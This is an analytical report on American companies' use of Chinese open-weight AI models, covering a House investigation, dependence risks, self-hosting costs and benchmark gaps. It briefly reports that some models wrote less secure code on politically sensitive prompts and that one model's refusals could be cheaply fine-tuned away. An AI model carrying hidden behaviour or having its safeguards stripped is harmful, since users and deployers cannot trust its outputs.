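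The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, argue that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese developers, that Beijing wants this, and that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests miss. Their investigation began in April and drew on documents and briefings from three companies. It also drew on classified briefings, so outsiders can't check all of the evidence.

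### What three companies told the investigators

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb told House investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An outside provider owns the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so Airbnb still trusts another company with the text.

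The food-delivery company DoorDash came under investigation in July after its co-founder Andy Fang announced that it was using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in its internal code-review system, with better results than from American models alone. 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026) reports that the chairmen asked for a list of every Chinese model in use and every safety test. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's research lab had found that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the older Anthropic models it had relied on.

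DoorDash told the investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each in computing and operation. At that low threshold, all 25 together might have cost as little as $125,000, so the count doesn't show how much of DoorDash's work depends on them. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company expected to move most other uses to different models with almost no delay.

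Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold its flagship model, Composer 2, under its own name but built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The chairmen write that this "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". A company that had banned Chinese weights from its own servers could therefore have been using them through Cursor without knowing it.

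Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Spending figures therefore miss much of the use of these models. The chairmen also report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, although a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model. They call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's review of about the first 20 pages found no allegation that any of the three had broken a law.

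### Cheap to adopt, hard to leave

The chairmen expect less favourable terms to follow today's low prices. They write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

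An export restriction would keep a company from getting the next version of a model, but the company would still have the weights it already holds. This is Sharma's central point about dependence in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). If an insurer has fine-tuned Kimi on its claims and Moonshot stops publishing weights, the insurer has to repeat the fine-tuning on another developer's weights to get a better model. It can reuse its training data and test cases, which saves much of the work. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, considers the dependence "shallow" for now, because a user who can retrain on an American model next quarter is still free to choose another developer. She worries that fine-tuned models, tools and trained engineers will accumulate around the Chinese model families faster than users can switch.

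A decision by the Chinese government could bind all Chinese developers at once. Competition among them gives customers some protection, since they can try DeepSeek or Z.ai if Moonshot raises its prices. But a company that switches often may still be switching from one Chinese model to another. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

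There is good evidence of a state strategy, though that strategy doesn't explain everything the developers do. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces official support partly to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing the weights lets developers abroad improve the models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to run them. The paper also quotes a Chinese legal scholar who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

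The developers have commercial motives too. A director at Zhipu (Z.ai) said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Chinese companies don't all follow one plan, however. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists geopolitical prestige among five reinforcing causes, alongside low training costs and a wish to undercut American labs' revenue. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds several business strategies behind the models and describes their long-term viability as uncertain. This matters to customers because a developer that loses money on free models may stop publishing them, even without an order from Beijing.

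Beijing had not cut off the supply of open weights by late 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that the government can stop releases but allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The greater risk may be to future models. By July the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and some Chinese scholars want the state to block publication of the most sensitive ones.

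### Hidden behaviour and misuse

The chairmen also warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cite researchers who found that some models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. 观察者网, a Chinese news site, replies that there is so far no evidence that backdoors are widespread. The two claims are compatible, and a company cannot use either to determine whether the particular file it has downloaded is safe.

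Much of the rest of the security case concerns attackers' use of these models. The chairmen report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete tools for exploiting software flaws. For an estimated $4,400, someone could reduce its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also cite public reports of break-ins at large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are reasons to worry about publishing powerful weights, but weaker reasons for a bank to avoid running them, because attackers can download the weights whatever the bank decides.

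### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later paid to remove the equipment, and the work is still unfinished six years on. According to Sharma, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion and then had to provide another $3 billion as approved costs rose to $4.98 billion.

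| Feature | Chinese network equipment | Downloaded Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Why customers choose it | Low price and adequate performance | Low price, strong performance and freedom to customise |
| Supplier's role after delivery | Often provides updates and maintenance | None is necessary; the company can run the model offline |
| Reason to return to the supplier | Spare parts, updates and new equipment | Better models |
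| How to remove it | Replace hardware site by site | Load another model, adapt the application and retest |
| How easy it is to find | Equipment stands at known sites | Modified copies can carry other names |

The comparison is weakest on remote control. The chairmen's own evidence includes a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. An American company can isolate a model in the same way. The committees accept that hosting on American servers greatly reduces the chance that user data will go straight to China. Some risk remains if the company connects the model to tools that can reach the internet, but the company decides whether to do that.

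Chinese models should also be easier to remove than telecom equipment. The chairmen are right that replacing a deeply embedded model can take months, as DoorDash's estimate shows. But DoorDash could replace most of its other Chinese models almost at once, and no carrier could have replaced its radio masts that quickly. Airbnb's daily volume on Qwen doesn't show how long a replacement would take. Anysphere probably has the hardest task, since it would have to repeat its further training on a different base model.

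Model weights are harder to trace than equipment. Cheung and Wang report that developers have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, and Composer 2 shows that a commercial product can conceal its origin. The chairmen also write that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products.

Sharma thinks the comparison with Huawei fails for the weights but holds for the products and services offered with them. She notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of Chinese spies using a Huawei backdoor, and argues that China gained power by becoming a supplier its customers couldn't do without. In developing countries, Chinese companies now offer models together with chips, cloud services and engineer training. An American company that runs Qwen on Nvidia accelerators in an American cloud depends on very little of that package. The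 Huawei case gives such a company good reason to keep an inventory of its models and test a replacement in advance, but it is a weaker argument for refusing Chinese weights altogether.

### Recommendations and replies

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want a national programme to build American open-weight models, a standard for establishing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product is built on. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and keep them out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

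Neither Smalley nor IANS reports a call for a general ban on private use. For Airbnb's customer support, the main effect might be a duty to disclose the model's origin. A defence contractor or a power company has much more reason to avoid Chinese weights now, because it might have to remove them later. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered federal civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

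None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. In July DoorDash had said it supported American leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit the wider economy as well as the biggest companies. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed ideological divisions and technological blockades.

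Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the chairmen, telling Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". But Airbnb, at least, took the precaution of keeping its models on American servers. The chairmen are more sympathetic to the companies' reasons. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they recognise that these models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

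### Where Anthropic stands

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers but opposes a ban on open weights. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei calls open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a "public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights or whether American businesses use them. He writes that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

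Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models from any country may carry more of these risks than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and a release can't be undone. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce these risks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

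He also supports keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so he has a commercial interest in them. He doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its tests. If the rule blocked its release, companies that host their own models could lose access to the strongest future ones.

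Amodei agrees with Microsoft's open letter that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but that developing a defence would take years.

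Commercial dependence is central to the chairmen's case but isn't one of Amodei's two fears. A company that shares his concerns but not theirs would have little reason to reject a modest Chinese model for summarising support calls.

### The American alternatives

The chairmen concede that no American developer yet matches the combination of price, performance and flexibility that attracts businesses to Chinese models. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But a model that ranks lower in general ability may still be good enough for a particular job. An American model might summarise Airbnb's support calls well enough, for example, and a company can check by testing the model on its own records.

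A buyer also needs some confidence that the developer will release a successor, and American developers differ in how likely they are to do so. Nvidia profits when companies run models on its chips, so it has a reason to keep publishing its Nemotron models. Sharma says most American companies handle open models as "a side project", and she treats Nvidia as the exception. OpenAI and Google earn money from stronger models that they keep closed, and Meta has already sidelined Llama. Inkling is the first model from Thinking Machines Lab, so the company has no record of regular releases.

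The chairmen want Washington to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct government agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post. This could help with training costs and provide steadier demand, but a company choosing a model now can't count on either. A company that wants a model of American origin should also check which base model the developer used, since an American company can sell a model built on a Chinese one, as happened with Composer 2.

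## Does hosting cost less than buying tokens?

Low prices draw many companies to open-weight models, but those prices are usually for tokens generated on someone else's hardware. Accelerators cost almost as much when idle as when busy, so whether a company saves money by hosting a model itself depends mostly on how many tokens it can generate on the hardware.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory, because reading them from disk for every token would be far too slow. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 GB at one byte each. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators. With 80 GB each, they have 640 GB in total, which is too little, but eight Nvidia H200s with 141 GB each have 1,128 GB, which leaves about a third free.

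Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, needs more than twice as much memory as GLM-5.2. Moonshot stores most of the model's weights in four bits but keeps some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the vLLM inference server, reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With B200s, which have less memory, it needs at least 16.

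Those are minimums. Nvidia's recipes for serving Moonshot AI's K3 use 16, 32 or 48 accelerators, depending on the chip, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64. K3's mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because each token may need a different 16 of the model's 896 routed experts.

### Why the smallest cluster serves people badly

In July 2026, a user posted measurements of K3 running on a 16-chip H200 cluster to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model. The weights filled about 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB. After other overheads, the cluster had room for the intermediate results of only about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million that K3 can accept in one prompt. Four coding agents with 100,000 tokens of history each would not have fit.

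The cluster produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. Batching explains the difference. To produce a token, a chip has to read the active weights from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If several requests need the same weights, the chip can read them once for all the requests.

Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. If K3 chose experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 44% of them, and each expert in use would handle only 1.3 tokens on average. With 1,000 tokens in the batch, each expert would handle about 18. A hosting firm with thousands of customers can fill batches that large all day, but a company with a few hundred employees often can't.

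The chips also have to exchange results while they work on each token. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, connected two eight-chip servers with InfiniBand, a fast network link. It warns that without special settings, K3 locks up at the first exchange between the servers. Spreading the model over many machines can raise total output, but vLLM's developers found that limited network bandwidth can then slow each user's answer.

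A model split across 16 chips may stop working if one chip fails, so a company that can't tolerate an outage needs either a second set of machines or an account with a hosting firm as a backup.

### From hourly cost to cost per token

The basic formula is short:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the fleet ÷ millions of tokens actually served per hour**

If accelerators cost $4 an hour each, the 64 that Moonshot recommends cost $256 an hour, or about $2.24 million a year. If a hosted service charges $3 per million tokens, the company has to serve about 85 million tokens an hour around the clock, or about 23,700 a second, for self-hosting to cost the same.

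The company also pays for idle hours, so its cost per token depends on how many tokens it actually serves. If a fleet costs $3 per million tokens at full load around the clock but employees use it only 40 hours a week, the cost rises to $12.60 per million. Overnight work, such as summarising the day's calls, would lower that figure, and an extra machine for peak hours would raise it.

Current prices make the target harder to reach. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for the week to 28 November of $10.85 for a B300, $9.52 for a B200, $6.88 for an H200 and $2.95 for an older H100. At the B300 rate, 64 GPUs cost $694 an hour, or $6.1 million a year.

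Hosted services charge different prices for input and output. Moonshot AI's *Product Pricing* lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Lambda's speed test used four input tokens for each output token, a ratio Lambda considers typical of long coding and document work. At that ratio, Moonshot's price for K3 averages $5.40 per million tokens. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, priced at $2 for input and $10 for output, averages $3.60, although it is about the same size and probably costs about as much to run.

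| Fleet | Cost per hour | Hosted price per million tokens | Tokens per hour to break even | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chips at an illustrative $4 | $256 | $3.00 | 85 million | 370 |
| 64 B300s against Kimi K3 | $694 | $5.40 | 129 million | 558 |
| 64 B300s against Kimi K3.1 Pro | $694 | $3.60 | 193 million | 837 |
| 16 B200s against Kimi K3 | $152 | $5.40 | 28 million | 490 |
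| 8 H200s, smaller model at an illustrative $1 | $55 | $1.00 | 55 million | 1,911 |

In Lambda's test, a small cluster of 16 B200s processed 1,492 tokens a second, counting both input and output, or about 93 per chip. At the November rent, that works out to about $28 per million tokens, five times Moonshot's price. Users waited more than nine seconds on average for the first token, and the slowest 1% waited about 80 seconds or longer.

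A well-run service should do better than Lambda's test, which sent only 32 requests at a time and used an early version of the software. On 16 newer GB300 chips, vLLM's developers raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. That result mainly measures the speed of one answer, so it doesn't show that a busy cluster would triple its total output.

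Older chips cost less per hour to rent. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour in July. At that rent, each chip has to process only about 103 tokens a second to match Moonshot's average price for K3. But older chips are slower, partly because they can't calculate directly in K3's four-bit format. The H200 cluster has the same limitation and produced only about nine output tokens a second per chip in its busiest test, which used short prompts.

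### A smaller model

Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them for each token, according to Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.6* (2026). K3 activates 104 billion. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* describes how to run K2.6 on one server with eight H200s. Renting such a server costs about $55 an hour at November prices, or $482,000 a year.

The company risks much less money than it would with 64 B300s, but it doesn't necessarily save any, because hosted services also charge less for smaller models. If the hosted price averaged $1 per million tokens, the server would have to process 55 million tokens an hour to break even. At $3, it would have to process 18 million. For any model, each chip's break-even rate, in millions of tokens an hour, is its hourly rent divided by the hosted price per million tokens.

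A smaller model lets a company match its hardware to its demand more closely. The company can start with one server and add a second when the first is full, whereas even the smallest useful K3 cluster may have more capacity than it needs.

### What caching does to the comparison

Coding agents resend the same text many times, because each new step includes the history of the job. Caching lets the server skip most of the work on the repeated part. Moonshot passes on some of the saving by charging $0.30 per million input tokens found in its cache, instead of $3.

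This can change the average price a great deal. WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale* reports a panel speaker's estimate that cached tokens make up about 80% of what agents consume. WEKA, which hosted the panel, sells storage and memory products for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the estimate. With 80% cached input, 15% fresh input and 5% output, K3's average price would fall from $5.40 to $1.44 per million tokens.

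A self-hosted server can also reuse earlier results, so it would process more tokens an hour on this work than Lambda measured. But it needs enough memory to store those results, and K3 makes them difficult to keep because most of its layers continually overwrite a fixed-size record of the text so far. vLLM therefore saves copies of that record at chosen points, such as the end of a prompt or every 32,000 tokens. A company with many agents may need extra storage for these copies. It should compare costs using its own traffic, because the price list alone gives little indication of how much of that traffic could reuse saved results.

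### The 2025 break-even study

The most detailed academic comparison is *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, September 2025). It calculates how many months a company would need to recover the price of its own accelerators, matching nine open models against closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The method is to estimate how many tokens the chips can produce in a month and what a closed provider would charge for the same number. Self-hosting breaks even when the accumulated provider charges equal the purchase price of the chips plus the electricity bills over the same period.

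| Open model | Chips | Hardware cost | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 3.9 to 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 A100s | $60,000 | 4.3 to 34.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 8.7 to 69.3 |

The short break-even times come from comparisons with Claude 4 Opus, which then cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The long ones come from comparisons with GPT-5, which cost $1.25 and $10. So the choice of closed model changed the break-even time about eightfold.

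The study assumes that the accelerators run at full capacity for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Its hardware costs cover the accelerators but not the servers or the network, and it leaves staff and maintenance costs to future work. The text describes 54 pairings, but the results table shows 45, and the monthly capacities fit 22 working days better than the assumed 20.

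The formula's assumption of two output tokens for every input token favours self-hosting, because output tokens are much more expensive. Document work usually involves more input than output. With two input tokens for every output token, Kimi K2 would take about 124 months to break even against GPT-5, instead of 69.

Staff costs would change the results even more. At full use, the Kimi K2 cluster saves about $3,400 a month against GPT-5, but one engineer at an illustrative $200,000 a year costs nearly $17,000 a month, so the cluster would never pay for itself. Against Claude 4 Opus, the break-even time would rise from under nine months to nearly 22. The $2,000 graphics card, which looks like the safest investment in the study, saves less than $900 a month against GPT-5, about the cost of a little over a day of the engineer's time.

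Token prices have since fallen while accelerator rents have risen, and both changes make self-hosting on rented machines less competitive with buying tokens. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The hourly rent for a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months on one index, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Models have also grown, and Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, which had 1 trillion.

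GPU rents may be starting to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply at the end of November. Price measures also differ. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, but the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an April price of only $3.68 an hour. Even at that rent, Lambda's cluster would cost about $11 per million tokens, twice Moonshot's average price for K3.

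### Owning the machines

High rents strengthen the case for buying hardware. The 中财网 article estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months, which implies a price of about $59,000 per chip if it is rented constantly at $8.92 an hour. At that price, 64 chips would cost roughly $3.7 million, less than renting them for a year.

IntuitionLabs gives a more cautious figure for the older H100. It estimates that owning one, including power, cooling and networking, becomes cheaper than renting after 18 to 24 months of continuous, heavy use. Getting the hardware can also be difficult. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rented chips as very hard to find in early 2026, and IntuitionLabs reports waits of three to seven months for some new Nvidia chips.

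The yearly cost of an owned fleet might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 64 B200s at $59,000, written off over four years | $940,000 |
| Power and cooling | 2 kilowatts per chip at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $170,000 |
| Staff | Four engineers at $250,000 each | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $2.1 million |

All of these figures except the chip price and the electricity rate are illustrative. The total is close to the $2.24 million in the first example, but half of it now pays for staff. Four engineers would be a small team to run and secure the service day and night. Getting a model to start can also take time. The user with the H200 cluster first tried vLLM, but a bug made the weights take up about 130 GB on each chip, and doubling the number of chips barely helped. They had to switch to SGLang and fix two more problems.

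Depreciation is harder to predict. SemiAnalysis' index of H100 rental prices fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so H100s bought early lost market value quickly. If newer chips made the B200s uneconomic after only two years, the annual cost of the fleet would rise to about $3 million.

### The price of control

Comparing the cost of self-hosting with that of a closed model mixes two decisions, which model to use and who runs it. Comparing self-hosting with managed inference of the same model isolates the second decision, so the difference in cost is what the company pays for control.

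Doubleword, which hosts Moonshot AI's K3, charges the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot for immediate answers, and half that for work that can wait up to 24 hours. It can afford the discount partly because this work fills hours when its machines would otherwise be idle.

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 claims staff, and each of them asks the model to summarise 50 documents a day. If each request uses 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the insurer processes 500 million tokens a day, or 125 billion in a year of 250 working days. Its annual bill would depend on the arrangement:

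| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Closed model at Claude 4 Opus's 2025 price | $3.4 million |
| Kimi K3 on the insurer's own 64 B200s | $2.1 million |
| Kimi K3 through managed inference | $675,000 |
| Closed model at GPT-5's 2025 price | $375,000 |
| Kimi K3 through managed inference, overnight | $338,000 |

The closed-model prices come from Pan and colleagues' study and are out of date, but they show how much the savings from self-hosting depend on what it is compared with. If the insurer had been paying for Claude 4 Opus, hosting K3 itself would save about $1.3 million a year. Moving to a managed K3 service would save twice that, with no machines to buy. On these assumptions, the insurer would pay over $1.4 million a year more for the control of hosting K3 itself than it would for the managed service.

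Even that estimate understates the cost of self-hosting. To finish the work within an eight-hour day, the fleet would have to process more than 17,000 tokens a second, or 271 per chip, nearly three times the rate in Lambda's test. The fleet would match the managed price only if the insurer had about 390 billion tokens of work a year, three times its actual volume. K3 also always reasons before it answers, and its reasoning counts as output. Its default setting is the highest of three effort levels, so an insurer that left it unchanged could use far more than 1,000 output tokens per summary.

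The managed price may rise. Phillips argues that AI companies charge less than their costs and that the gap is growing, and the House chairmen reported heavy losses at Chinese developers. Hosting its own model could protect a company against a price rise. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the software company Smartsheet, told Kulp that most software vendors are probably considering open-weight models as a hedge against volatile token prices. However, a company that rents accelerators still faces a volatile price. Owning them gives better protection, but newer chips may make them obsolete.

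Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, told Kulp that open models become "a no-brainer" to consider once a company has enough traffic and needs to control its costs. That is true of choosing an open model, but self-hosting one also requires steady demand. The best candidates are companies that already have a platform team and spare accelerators, or that can keep a smaller model in constant use. For most others, self-hosting a model the size of K3 is likely to cost more than managed inference, so the reason to do it would have to be control.

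### What would settle the question

Better price data is becoming available. On 1 December 2026 S&P Global's Platts unit, best known for oil and gas prices, began publishing daily prices for H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips, both per chip-hour and per million output tokens. Cloud companies, businesses and traders still have to adopt the measure (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). SemiAnalysis also tracks how many tokens different chips produce per dollar when running K3.

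A company can't learn from either source how busy its own machines would be. It could find out by recording its traffic hour by hour for a month, then renting a cluster for a few days and replaying the busiest and quietest periods. It could then add the cost of staff and a backup to the cost of the cluster, divide the total by the tokens served, and compare the result with a managed provider's quote for the same model and traffic.

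Answering the wider question requires records from real deployments, which Pan and colleagues also call for. The most useful evidence would be a full year of accounts from several companies that host a frontier-class model, including their staff costs, idle hours and outages, compared with what managed inference would have cost them.

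## How much capability does a company give up?

A low price per token helps only if the model can do the work. Developers publish test scores with every release, but they choose the tests and settings, so a buyer learns more from independent evaluations. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published a detailed evaluation of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, and CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time.

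### GLM-5.2 on the government's own servers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a set-up much like a self-hosting company's. The evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. They chose the FP8 version, which stores each weight in eight bits instead of sixteen, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users.

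The evaluators tested the closed models through APIs, with system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Ordinary customers have those safeguards on, so they may get less out of the closed models on security work than the evaluators did.

| Test | Task | Questions published? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
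| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser engine | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

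GLM-5.2's half-point lead over Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond is too small to be meaningful, because each score has a standard error of about two points. GLM-5.2 trails by 19 points on PortBench, which is about three times the combined standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI wrote the benchmark and has not published it.

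Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Why the gap is wider on unpublished tests

A model's training text can include published test questions, often with their answers, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which is legitimate but raises its score more than its general ability. Neither helps much with a test that nobody outside the testing body has seen.

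Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 still scored little more than half as much as either closed model. Some of the difference between benchmarks comes from a ceiling effect. When every model gets more than 90% of the questions right, the better ones have little room to pull ahead. Comparing the odds of success partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer were about twice GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond and about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, so a real difference between the benchmarks remains.

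The type of work matters too. Each GPQA Diamond question needs a single answer, whereas PortBench and ExploitBench tasks require a long series of steps in which an early mistake can spoil the rest. CAISI didn't run a public equivalent of PortBench, so its results can't separate the effect of keeping a test private from the effect of long tasks.

Artificial Analysis had the same difficulty with its general index. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models had nearly saturated it, and it gave more weight to held-out questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After a larger revision on 27 October, 60% of the index used private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the scores Willison listed for the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 and GPT-6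 Astra had 53. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at maximum effort.

That revision also removed GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Kimi had almost equalled Opus 5.5, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks that counts for 15% of the total. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by 25 points on the science test. If Artificial Analysis measured a similar difference, that test would account for nearly 4 of the 12 points. A company that does no scientific computing can disregard that part of the gap.

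### What "months behind" means

Analysts often express the gap as the number of days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time. On that scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

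By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. A company's lag grows in the same way when it installs a model and keeps it for a year. Moonshot's API customers also had the model 12 days before the weights were available to self-hosting companies.

A short lag can still mean a large gap in capability when closed models are improving quickly. The measured gap also depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but on PortBench it hadn't caught up with a model from February. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against tracking the gap with one fixed set of tests, since "every benchmark is a product of a particular era".

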